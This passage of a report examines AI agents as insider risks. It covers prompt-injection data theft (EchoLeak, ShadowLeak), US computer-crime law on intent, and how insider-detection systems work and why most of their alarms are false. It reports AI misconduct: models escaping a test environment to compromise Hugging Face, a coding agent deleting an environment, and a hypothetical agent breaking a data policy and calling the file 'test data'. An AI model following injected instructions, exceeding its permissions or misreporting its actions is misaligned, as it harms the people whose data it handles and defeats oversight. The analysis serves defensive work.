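The company may also have no access to the evidence. In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers used an email with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature take private data from a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The AI service's own computers sent the data out, so the company's records of its staff's browsers and laptops might not show this.

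### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

By the time EchoLeak became public, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", had seen variants of the same attack in about a dozen products. He thinks they share three features: the AI system can read private data, takes in text that an attacker might have written, and can send information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warns that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines all three.

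An attacker can steal data through an AI agent that combines three ordinary abilities: reading confidential files, reading outside text and sending data out. If an agent reads customer files but no outside text, the attacker has no way to instruct it. An agent that only summarises public web pages may follow hidden instructions, but it has nothing confidential to reveal. If an agent reads both but can't send anything out, the attacker may corrupt its answers but won't receive the data. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, because they can't reliably stop the model from following the instructions.

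It is hard to stop an agent from sending data out. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link. An email account is riskier still because it holds private messages, accepts messages from anyone and can send data out. The claims handler's agent needs customer files, customers' letters and probably email to do its job. Several agents can also have the dangerous combination between them, as when a research agent reads a malicious web page and passes the page's instructions to a trusted financial agent.

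The rule concerns data theft, but an agent can do other damage even if it has no way to send data out. If it can delete records, an attacker may be able to destroy them by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

### Malicious employees with AI tools

Now suppose the claims handler wants to sell the insurer's customer list. The claims system shows her one file at a time, and copying thousands by hand would take weeks. She can't program, but an AI tool can write a script for her, or an agent signed in under her account can do the copying. An AI tool can also suggest what to do afterwards. US prosecutors say that Muneeb Akhter, whom a government contractor had just dismissed, deleted a government database and then asked an AI tool how to clear system logs.

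AI gives such people skill but not, by itself, access. A claims handler with the best AI model would still lack the privileges that Terry Childs had in San Francisco. The added skill matters most where a company has relied on employees not knowing how to exploit access they already have. It is unclear how many malicious insiders use AI this way, and most insider statistics would count them among deliberate cases without distinguishing them.

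### How the threat model changes

A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. If an insurer's threat model covers only employees misusing their own accounts, AI adds the following cases to it.

| | Who acts | With what access | At what speed | Leaving what trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee misuses a file without AI | The employee | Her own account | As fast as she can open files | Her name in the log |
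| Employee pastes data into an outside tool | The employee, usually meaning no harm | Her own account, then the tool provider's systems | Seconds | Often little beyond a visit to a website |
| Assistant finds an over-shared file | The assistant, answering her question | Everything she can open | Seconds | A search or file access under her name |
| Agent goes wrong | The agent, with nobody checking each step | Often all of its creator's access | Possibly hundreds of actions before anyone looks | Often the creator's name, not the agent's |
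| Outsider steers an agent | An outsider, through the agent | The agent's access | As soon as the agent reads the planted text | Requests that look valid, and sometimes nothing in the company's own records |
| Malicious employee uses AI | The employee, with software doing the work | Her own account | Much faster than by hand | Her name in the log, and perhaps her questions to the AI tool |

An employee's name in a log used to be fairly good evidence of who had acted, unless someone had stolen her password. With agents, it is weaker evidence even when her credentials are safe.

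### Who calls AI agents insiders?

Wendi Whitmore, the chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, wrote in her introduction to the company's predictions for 2026 that an insider threat could be "a rogue AI agent". SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* reports her concern about a "superuser problem", in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight, and about future "doppelganger" agents that could approve payments or contracts on behalf of executives. Her colleague Helmut Reisinger went further in Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider*, which gives the company's view that agents may be a greater threat than people. Microsoft calls agents that attackers turn against their owners "double agents".

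In the Trellix survey, 78 percent of security chiefs included "AI agents and machine identities" in their definition of insider risk. That category is broader than AI, because a machine identity can be the account of any program, such as one that runs nightly backups. In a survey of 725 IT and security professionals for Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report*, only 45 percent classed AI copilots and generative AI tools as insider risk. In the same survey, 88 percent were concerned about autonomous agents as insiders, but 74 percent ranked negligent insiders as their top concern, according to Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact*.

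In the Trellix survey, 95 percent of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any link and doesn't measure how many incidents were serious. On average, companies attributed 43 percent of their incidents to carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29 percent to deliberate abuse by such users and 28 percent to AI or autonomous systems. These categories can overlap because they mix who acted with why. If a careless employee gives an agent too much access and the agent deletes a folder, the case could count as carelessness or as AI, so the 28 percent doesn't measure how often agents go wrong by themselves.

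All these companies gain if customers see agents as dangerous insiders. Microsoft ends its report by introducing Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents, and Gurucul sells software for detecting insiders. Palo Alto Networks predicts wide adoption of an "AI firewall", which it calls the only thing that can stop attacks at machine speed. David C, who isn't selling a product, advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

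Vendors can also make agents look more numerous than they are. Palo Alto Networks states that "machines and agents" outnumber employees by 82 to 1, but elsewhere in the same document the ratio refers to machine identities. The median of seven agents in Nudge Security's data is a better guide to an ordinary company, though it covers only one vendor's customers and the agents its software can find. Some companies have far more. Microsoft has said it can see over 500,000 inside its own business, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

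People with less to gain than the vendors also support the idea. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, an opinion article for the trade publication Risk.net, argues that risk managers need a more adversarial approach because generative AI systems are uncertain. The vendors' surveys show that security staff now commonly count agents as insiders, but the surveys are poor evidence that agents cause more harm than people do.

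### Do agents only inherit old risks?

Some writers think the alarm is misplaced. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they receive. Centric Consulting likewise argues that the biggest risk is the years of neglected permissions that AI reveals. If they are right, a company should clean up its permissions before it buys a product to monitor its agents. Centric is a consultancy, so it may benefit if companies decide they need better governance.

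The argument is strongest for over-shared files. Once the insurer restricts the salary spreadsheet to the personnel department, its assistant can't show it to the claims handler. But "no new risk" is still an overstatement if risk includes likelihood, as in Carnegie Mellon's definition. A file that nobody would have found in ten years becomes a greater risk once the assistant arrives. Pasting data into chatbots is also largely an old habit, since people already pasted data elsewhere.

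Scott, at Immuta, considers the buildup of access a different problem in agents than in employees. Employees usually gather excess permissions gradually, through new roles and temporary projects, and security teams know how to look for them. An agent may act on behalf of several employees with different permissions, or create another agent to do part of a task, which raises questions about access that nobody considered when setting it up. A simpler difference is that an agent might not stop when a person would. A company may let a claims handler delete records because it trusts her to delete one when a customer asks and to stop if she finds herself deleting a thousand, so giving the same permission to an agent is riskier.

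Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI and data, also argues that the biggest risks lie outside the model. In his view, a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one under tight restrictions. He cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the test, and the network isolation was weaker than assumed. Lorica is right that these were human decisions about configuration. But the models also reportedly exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A mediocre model would have been much less likely to manage that, so how secure a test environment needs to be also depends on the capability of the model inside it.

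The inherited-risk view fails for prompt injection. The confused deputy is an old problem, and outsiders have always tried to trick employees, but EchoLeak didn't depend on neglected permissions. It could have worked even if the employee was entitled to see every file that Copilot searched for her. Permissions still limit the damage, and David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow. Tighter permissions would have reduced what EchoLeak could expose, but Copilot would still have followed the instructions in the email.

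## What makes misuse deliberate, for a person or an AI agent?

In an EchoLeak attack, the outsider acts deliberately and the employee does nothing wrong, but neither description quite fits Copilot. "Deliberate" and "accidental" are too coarse even for people. An employee who emails customer files home to finish some work sends them intentionally but means no harm, and she may or may not have thought about the risk. Criminal lawyers use finer categories for such cases.

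### From purpose to blameless mistake

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, defines four grades of fault. Someone acts purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause a result, and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. The failure has to be gross, so an ordinary slip falls below all four grades.

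Suppose the claims handler deletes a shared folder that held the only copies of some customers' letters. If she wanted to hurt the insurer by destroying them, she acted purposely. If she only wanted to free up space but knew that the letters would be lost, she acted knowingly. She was reckless if she suspected that there were no other copies and didn't check. She was negligent if the possibility never occurred to her, although the folder was called "Originals". If the IT department had told her that everything in it was a duplicate, she made a blameless mistake.

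Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires that the person was aware of the risk. Where a law doesn't specify a grade, the code requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness. A person who avoids confirming a fact can still count as knowing it. Under the code, she knows it if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes that it isn't.

The grades also apply separately to each part of an act, so a question about whether someone meant to do it has to specify which part. A claims handler who mistypes an address sends the email purposely but is mistaken about who will receive it. An employee who mails files home purposely moves the data, perhaps knowingly breaks a rule, and is at most reckless about a leak. Many of Verizon's misuse cases, in which the usual motive was convenience, are probably mixed in this way.

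MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, divides insiders who cause harm without malice into the negligent, the mistaken and the outsmarted. Negligent insiders know about the risk and don't care. Mistaken insiders make errors, often because they are handling security alongside many other tasks. Outsmarted insiders fall for a trick so new that nobody has trained them to spot it. Lawyers use "negligent" differently, because the *Model Penal Code* calls someone who knows about a risk and doesn't care reckless, and reserves negligence for people who didn't notice the risk.

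MITRE separates these groups because an outsmarted employee who is sent to remedial training or reported to her manager may feel helpless and stop trying to be careful. MITRE bases this on responses it has seen go wrong and gives no figures, but the claim fits the worry that staff who expect blame will hide their mistakes.

### Damage by an insider

Whether a careless employee has committed a crime can depend on the degree of fault. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, creates three offences of damaging a computer (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)).

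| Offence | Who can commit it | Fault required for the damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Anyone, including an insider with valid access | Intention | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Someone who intentionally accesses the computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Someone who intentionally accesses the computer without authorisation | None, but the victim must suffer loss as well as damage | 1 year |

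The longer terms require one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

An insider with permission to use the computer can therefore normally commit only the offence that requires intention. If the claims handler recklessly wipes a database that she is allowed to use, she commits none of the three, but a hacker who breaks in and is just as reckless could go to prison for five years. Congress wanted this difference. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted a 1996 Senate report, according to which insiders are liable "only if they intend to cause damage".

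Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web hosting company, and could change any setting on its network. Angry that the company had fired a colleague, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 backup files, disabling future backups and diverting executives' email to himself. He also set the VPN to fail the next time someone restarted the system, then left a resignation letter. Repairs cost over $130,000.

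Thomas argued that his job required him to delete files and take systems offline, so nothing he damaged as an employee could count as damage "without authorization". The judges disagreed because permission to delete some files for maintenance didn't cover every deletion, and each act of damage needed its own permission. The lack of a specific company policy on deleting backups didn't change the outcome. Intent was unusually easy to prove because he had told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his replacement's job harder.

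These offences also require "damage", which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Deleting customer records clearly qualifies, but copying them to a competitor may not, even if the leak badly hurts the customers, because the originals remain intact and usable.

### Permitted access for a bad purpose

A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. An employee's motive matters much less here because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

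Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate for a promised $5,000 or so. He used his own credentials and knew that department policy forbade the search. He didn't know that the FBI had arranged the deal. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

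Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, an employee breaks this law if she gets into a folder that is off limits to her, whatever her reason. She doesn't break it by opening a folder she is allowed to open, even if her reason is forbidden. Under the government's reading, the same employee could lawfully open a permitted folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. The majority replied that this reading would make a criminal of anyone who read the news on a work computer against company policy. The 1984 version of the law had mentioned the purposes for which a person used access, but Congress later removed that wording.

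Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that whether someone is "entitled" to information depends on the circumstances, as it does with other people's property. A valet with the keys to a car isn't entitled to take it on holiday. Most employers think about access this way. The majority conceded that the dissent might have had a point if the Act hadn't itself defined "exceeds authorized access". The ruling rejected the idea that breaking a rule about the use of data is by itself a form of hacking, but it left other laws in place, such as those on fraud and trade secrets.

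Lower courts have since applied the test to ordinary workplaces. According to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025), the Third Circuit held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that employees with legitimate access don't violate the Act by breaking computer-use policies unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking". The law firm Ogletree quotes the judges as writing that "the gates were up", meaning the employees had access, even though company policies prohibited them from using it as they did. The Supreme Court had left open whether a written policy could ever make access unauthorized under the Act.

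The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025) took this further. Jude Denis left a cancer charity after about a week, in a dispute over the job, but could still open a board member's email through a link on her own computer. A month later she began reading his messages and downloading internal documents. Her friend Frances Eddings then threatened to release thousands of them unless the charity paid $150,000 and a fee. A jury convicted both women under the Act. The appeals court, with one judge dissenting, threw out Eddings's conviction because the charity had taken no step to withdraw Denis's access before the downloads, and no contract tied that access to her job. The plainly bad purpose made no difference to whether the access was authorised.

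Under US law, the case against an insider thus depends on her intent if she deletes records she was allowed to open, but if she only reads records, it depends on whether the company had blocked her access to them. A company that wants the Act's protection for its most sensitive files has to restrict access to them, because a policy on acceptable reasons for opening them probably won't be enough.

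### One log line, five histories

Suppose the insurer's log shows that the claims handler's account exported 40,000 customer records and emailed them to an address outside the company. Her AI agent did this using access she had delegated to it. At least five different sequences of events could have produced that log entry.

She may have meant it. If a broker offered her money for the customer list and she told the agent to send it to him, she acted purposely and used the agent only as a faster way to copy the list.

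Her instruction may have been careless. She wanted a printing firm to write to the 400 customers affected by a price change, but she typed "send the printers the customer list", and the agent did. She may have been negligent if she never considered how many people were on the list. She was reckless if she saw the figure of 40,000 in a confirmation box, realised that might be too many and approved it to save time.

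The agent may have misread a clear instruction. She asked it to send only the records of the 400 affected customers, and it left that condition out of its search. She did nothing wrong in writing the request. Somebody may still have been at fault for letting the agent export the whole database without approval, particularly if they knew it made errors like this.

An outsider may have injected the instruction to send the customer file to the outsider's address, hiding it in a customer's letter that the claims handler asked the agent to summarize. In that case, the outsider acted purposely, and the claims handler is at most one of MITRE's outsmarted insiders.

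Or the agent may have "known" of a limit and exceeded it anyway. She asked it to get the 400 names to the printers by noon. The agent had opened the insurer's data policy, which forbade sending the full customer file outside without approval. Picking out the 400 names would have taken until the afternoon, so it sent the full file. Nobody had asked it to break the rule, and it wasn't trying to hurt anyone. A human assistant who did this would have knowingly broken the rule and been at least reckless about the customers' privacy.

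The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers these histories poorly. The claims handler was entitled to open the records, so after *Van Buren* she probably committed no access offence even if she sold them, and she didn't damage them. Prosecutors would have to use other laws. If the agent had deleted the records instead, she could be guilty of intentional damage only if she had ordered the deletion without permission. The outsider could also be guilty. But if the agent had deleted them against a rule it had read, there might be nobody to charge, because no person had intended the damage. The insurer couldn't use the Act to sue the agent's developer for careless design either, because the Act rules out civil claims over negligently designed software.

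Judges have so far avoided deciding whether an AI agent can have the required state of mind. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon tried to stop an AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser from operating on its shopping site. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 without answering that question. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the judges held that the Act's "whoever" means a person, that the assistant is a tool "however advanced", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site.

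The ruling depended heavily on how Perplexity had built the product. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers for analysis, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction, and they did not decide how the law would treat an agent that has more autonomy or contacts another company's servers directly. Calling the agent a tool works well when the claims handler sells the list. It works less well when the agent breaks a rule on its own. A tool that misbehaves is ordinarily considered a faulty product, and that description omits the fact that the agent had read the rule.

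### Whose intent should a company look at?

Security advisers have started to use the word "intent" for something broader than a state of mind. Forrester, the research firm where Kindervag named zero trust, insists that "a prompt is not intent". It defines an agent's intent as the relationship between the objective someone assigned to it, its constraints and the path of actions it selects over time. It then places intent in five layers:

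- maker intent, or what the developer designed the agent to do
- organisational intent, or why the company deployed it
- role intent, or what this user or job function should be allowed to request
- user intent, or what the person is trying to accomplish
- agent intent, or the path of actions that the agent selected.

The layers in Forrester's scheme help locate where things went wrong. When the claims handler sells the list, her aim as a user departs from what her role allows. When she words a request carelessly, her aim is legitimate but her prompt fails to convey it. But the layers don't distinguish an agent that misreads an instruction from one that obeys an injected instruction or breaks a rule it knows, because in each case the agent does something other than what the user wanted. The scheme also has no layer for the outsider. It can point an investigator to the agent, but establishing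 the grade of fault takes another kind of evidence.

Forrester also applies the idea too generously to the incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It writes that "the intent was not to hack a company" but to satisfy the models' objectives. A student who breaks into an office to photograph exam answers wants the answers, but he also breaks in on purpose. Under the *Model Penal Code*, purpose can concern the nature of a person's conduct as well as its result, so an innocent final goal doesn't make the means accidental. Whether a model has anything like purposes is disputed. But a company that speaks of an agent's intent at all should consider the steps the agent chose as well as its goal.

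Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models and from people "functionally indistinguishable" without relying on any of these distinctions. They require only authorised access and actions that can cause damage, and all five histories have both. That is a sensible test for whether an agent belongs in an insider risk programme, because a company shouldn't have to settle what an agent can intend before monitoring it.

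Pistillo and colleagues return to intent, however, when they describe particular harms. They adopt the US government's terms, in which a "leak" is a deliberate disclosure to the media and a "spill" is an accidental one. They say sabotage by a model could be an intentional threat "or, at best" an unintentional one. They also distinguish a model's mistakes from its misaligned actions, which follow from goals its developers or users didn't intend it to have. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The insurer might dismiss an employee who sold the list. If an agent misread an instruction, it needs a narrower export tool. If it followed an injected instruction, the insurer needs to keep customers' letters away from agents that can send data out. If it broke rules it had read, the insurer has to worry about every other agent running on the same model.

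A more radical view is that defenders should give up on intent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how outsiders might use public information to detect AI systems that had escaped human control. All three experts interviewed for its chapter on behaviour questioned intent as a basis for detection. One said that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour. Another pointed out that scientists haven't established whether current AI systems have goals the way people do. He also expected many incidents to fall between accident and attack, as when a person assigns a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods that nobody suggested or authorised. An Amazon coding agent did something similar in December 2025, when it deleted and rebuilt an entire environment instead of making a routine change, causing a 13-hour outage.

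The argument rests on only three interviews, and the experts were thinking more about rogue AI than about misdirected customer lists. They are surely right about an alarm that must go off while the export is still running. The alarm can respond to 40,000 records leaving the company but not to a motive, and the insurer would want to stop the transfer in all five cases. The argument is weaker for a later investigation, because the investigator may be able to compare what the agent did with the instruction, the policy and the customer's letter, if the company's records preserved them.

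### What it means to say that an agent "knew"

Saying that an agent knew about the export rule can mean that it had taken in the rule and that its actions depended on the rule, without implying that it was conscious of anything. People's knowledge can't be observed directly either. At Thomas's trial, colleagues testified that someone in his position would know what his change to the VPN would do.

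Bollinger and colleagues borrow a way of making this precise from Voudouris and colleagues, who work on measuring AI behaviour. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, but the fragility shows only when something strikes it. An AI system's tendencies likewise show only in particular situations. The formula is

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, π is the situation and θ stands for the system's hidden properties, which nobody can observe directly. The expression is the probability of the behaviour, given the situation and those properties. An experimenter keeps the system the same, changes one thing about the situation and sees how the probability changes.

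In the insurer's case, v is exporting the full customer file. Suppose an investigator runs the noon-deadline task 100 times without the data policy among the agent's documents and 100 times with it. If the agent exports the file 80 times without the policy and 10 times with it, its choices clearly respond to the rule. If it exports the file 80 times in both conditions, the agent either didn't notice the rule or noticed it and gave it no weight.

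Other behaviour can help separate those two explanations. If the agent describes the file as "test data" in its report to the claims handler, but only when the policy is present, it must have been using the rule for something other than obeying it, so the export was not a simple misreading. The investigator can test for injection by removing the hidden text from the customer's letter and checking whether the exports stop.

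The difference between purpose and knowledge also has a counterpart in agents. The investigator could give the agent an equally quick way to reach the 400 customers without sending the full file. If the agent takes it, the export was only a way to finish the job. If it keeps looking for ways to get the file out, disclosure starts to look like the aim. Negligence is harder to apply to agents. The *Model Penal Code* measures it against what a reasonable person would have noticed, and there is no agreed standard for what a reasonable agent should notice. It makes more sense to ask whether the people who chose the agent's instructions and permissions were negligent.

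Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind on AI models, but even a clear result shows only how a model tends to behave, and the insurer wants to know about one particular export. An agent that usually obeys the rule after reading it may still have overlooked it that time. The investigator also needs to test the same version of the model, with the same tools and documents, because changing any of those could also change the behaviour.

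## How is misuse detected, and why are most alarms false?

Companies rely mainly on two kinds of software to detect insider activity that may need investigating. Data-loss rules look for particular information being sent to particular places. Behaviour analytics learns a user's or program's normal activity and scores departures from it.

### Rules about what may leave

A data-loss rule checks what a message contains and where it is going. Suppose the insurer forbids staff to send customer records outside the company. When the claims handler presses "send", software on her laptop or the mail server searches the message and its attachments for patterns, such as the format of a policy number. It then compares the recipient's address with a list of approved ones. If the content matches and the address isn't on the list, the software blocks the message, asks her to confirm it or alerts the security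 team. Administrators can set a threshold so that the software allows a letter to a customer containing one policy number but stops a spreadsheet containing 40,000 of them.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind at Uber, where staff had been exposing passwords and keys through AI coding tools. Before a prompt leaves the laptop, a script searches it for strings that have the format of a known type of key or look too random to be ordinary text, and it can block the prompt if it finds one. In hundreds of thousands of sessions, the script flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials. That is a very high proportion, but it doesn't account for any secrets the script missed.

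The Uber rule works because a key has a recognisable form and hardly ever belongs in a prompt. A similar rule would be hard to write for a business plan that somebody has retyped in her own words, because the text has no such form. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance. In *Facade*, an account of Google's system for detecting insiders, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) judge it nearly impossible to keep rules up to date for everything an attacker might try, because attackers' methods and the company's own systems change too fast.

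### Scoring departures from normal

Behaviour analytics needs no description of the misuse. It starts by collecting events such as logins, file openings, sent emails and USB drive connections, each recorded with an account name and a time.

The software builds baselines from these. The claims handler's personal baseline might be 40 customer files a day, nearly all from her region and opened during office hours. A baseline for her role describes what claims handlers generally do. The software can compare a new employee with this baseline, and it can also show that the whole department is busy after a storm.

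The software then scores each day or each event. A simple score measures how far a person's count for the day is from their average, in units of their usual day-to-day variation. If someone averages 40 files a day and that variation is 10 files, a day with 90 files scores 5. The software combines the scores for each person, ranks everyone and sends the highest to an analyst.

Counting files won't catch someone who opens a single valuable document, so Google's Facade, in use since 2018, scores individual accesses. It describes an employee mainly by the colleagues she meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with, and a document by who has opened it before. Without needing examples of past attacks, a neural network learns to place employees close to documents they have opened and far from documents paired with them at random. The distance between an employee and a document becomes the anomaly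 score.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this training ranks events by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(document | employee's context) / P(document)

Suppose a report on flood claims accounts for one in 1,000 document accesses across the insurer, but one in ten among people in the claims handler's position. The lift is 100, so if she opens the report, that access gets a low anomaly score. If people in her position opened it a tenth as often as staff in general, the lift would be 0.1 and the score would be high. Opening a rarely used document is therefore not suspicious in itself.

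Facade also discards odd events that several people in similar jobs produced at about the same time, since such events probably had a business reason. It then groups the remaining events by person, clusters each person's similar actions, and counts only the highest score in each cluster. As a result, fifty requests to one internal website count for less than a few odd actions of different kinds.

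### The base-rate arithmetic

If 10 people in a company of 10,000 misuse their access in a given month, the base rate is 0.1 percent. A detector that catches 95 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag, on average, 9.5 misusers and about 100 of the 9,990 others. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be right.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, produces the same answer. With M for misuse and A for an alarm,

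P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)]

= (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087.

The table varies the two rates.

| Misusers caught | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

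Catching every misuser barely changes the share of alarms that are right, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent raises it to nearly half. Even a detector that misses half the misusers is easier to work with at the lower rate than one that catches them all at the higher rate, though more misuse goes undetected.

A false-alarm rate also means little without a time period. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of people each working day rather than each month, it produces about 2,000 false alarms in a 20-day month. If each misuser acts on only one of those days, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be correct.

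Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be right, and he expected that people would stop responding. His intrusion numbers were assumptions, and he was thinking more of hackers than of staff. But misuse by staff is presumably rare too, and logs have grown much larger since 1999.

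### A simulated company with 70 villains

Researchers seldom have real records of misuse by employees, because few companies will share them. Most have tested their detectors on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, which contains simulated logs from a fictional organisation.

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how a team built this kind of data for a US defence research programme. The data was meant to resemble the logs from every workstation in a large organisation over 500 days. Linked models determined who knew whom, which computers and files people used, what they wrote about and how satisfied they were with their jobs. The team then added a small number of misuse stories developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee becomes unhappy after layoffs in her group, starts keeping irregular hours and uploads documents to Dropbox for her own gain.

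Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that they chose most of the settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real data. A researcher can use the dataset to check that a detector finds the 0.1 percent of staff who use USB drives most, but not to learn whether such people are more likely to be thieves, because in the dataset that depends on what the designers assumed.

The dataset also holds few misusers. Release 4.2 has 70 among about 1,000 employees, release 5.2 has 99 among about 2,000, and release 6.2 has five among about 4,000. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to reproduce sequences of innocent activity. If it reproduced a user's activity badly, the system flagged that user. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured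 Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used two language models without special training. One rated each stretch of ten log entries on 17 risk indicators, and the other classified the stretches from those ratings.

| Detector | CERT release | Malicious share of the test | Misuse caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | 4.2 | 70 of 100 users | 100% | 99% |
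| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | 5.2 | 99 of 159 users | 100% | 90% |
| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | 6.2 | 5 of 125 users | 100% | 42% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | 5.2 | 46% of stretches | 94% | 49% |

The transformer's results mostly show the effect of the base rate. It wrongly flagged one innocent user in 30 in the first test and seven in 120 in the third. Those rates aren't far apart, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 99 to 42 percent because misusers were scarcer in the third test. If it wrongly flagged innocent users in release 6.2 at the third test's rate, it would produce over 230 false alarms for five true ones.

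The language models did much worse than their 94 percent suggests. Only 49 percent of the system's alarms were correct, compared with 46 percent if it had flagged every stretch of activity. Judging by its totals, it wrongly flagged about 86 percent of the innocent stretches. These came from just before and after each insider's misuse, which may have made them unusually hard to classify. Even so, Alghamdi and colleagues expect a smaller share of correct alarms on ordinary activity. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might do better, but it would have to raise far fewer false alarms.

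Other recent scores look better. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites an F1 score of 0.89 on release 6.2 for a language model fine-tuned by Song and colleagues. F1 combines the share of misuse caught with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. But *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) warns against comparing such scores directly when studies use different releases and count different things, such as users or days.

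### From the simulation to a real company

High CERT scores may not carry over to a real company, even apart from the base rate. Kantchelian and colleagues find real employees far more varied and unpredictable than simulated ones, so a detector tuned to the simulation will probably raise more false alarms in a real company. Detector designers can also look up the types of misuse in CERT in advance, while employers have no complete list of the types they will face. Alghamdi and colleagues, for example, chose their 17 indicators to cover every type documented in the dataset. Flynt reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation with 15 types of insider attack.

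Misuse can be even harder to detect in real logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes several detection systems that combine different signals. On CERT, the combination caught half as much misuse as simpler detectors but raised only a fiftieth of the false alarms. The paper also reports a test on 1.05 billion real login events recorded over 58 days, including attacks by a "red team" hired to play intruders. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the standard systems found none of the 169 attack cases. Adding another signal produced one useful alert, which covered 19 cases. The logs contained only logins, so the systems had no file or email data to analyze.

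A compromise is to add invented misuse to real activity, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. Google had employees act out the misuse at work. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks using their own access to find sensitive material outside their normal jobs, such as plans for the company's next device. They chose their own methods, and Facade had to distinguish their activity from that of more than 100,000 people.

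Examining the 10 people Facade ranked highest each day caught three or four of the 15 volunteers. This is impressive for a company so large that 10 people are less than 0.01 percent of the workforce. But attackers are so rare that most alarms were still false. Over the two weeks, analysts would have examined at least 100 people to find those three or four, and would have missed the other 11 or 12. The test also assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker whenever they examined one.

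*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language-model system cut manual log review by about 90 percent at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. This figure doesn't measure how much misuse the system misses.

### Agents have no normal working day

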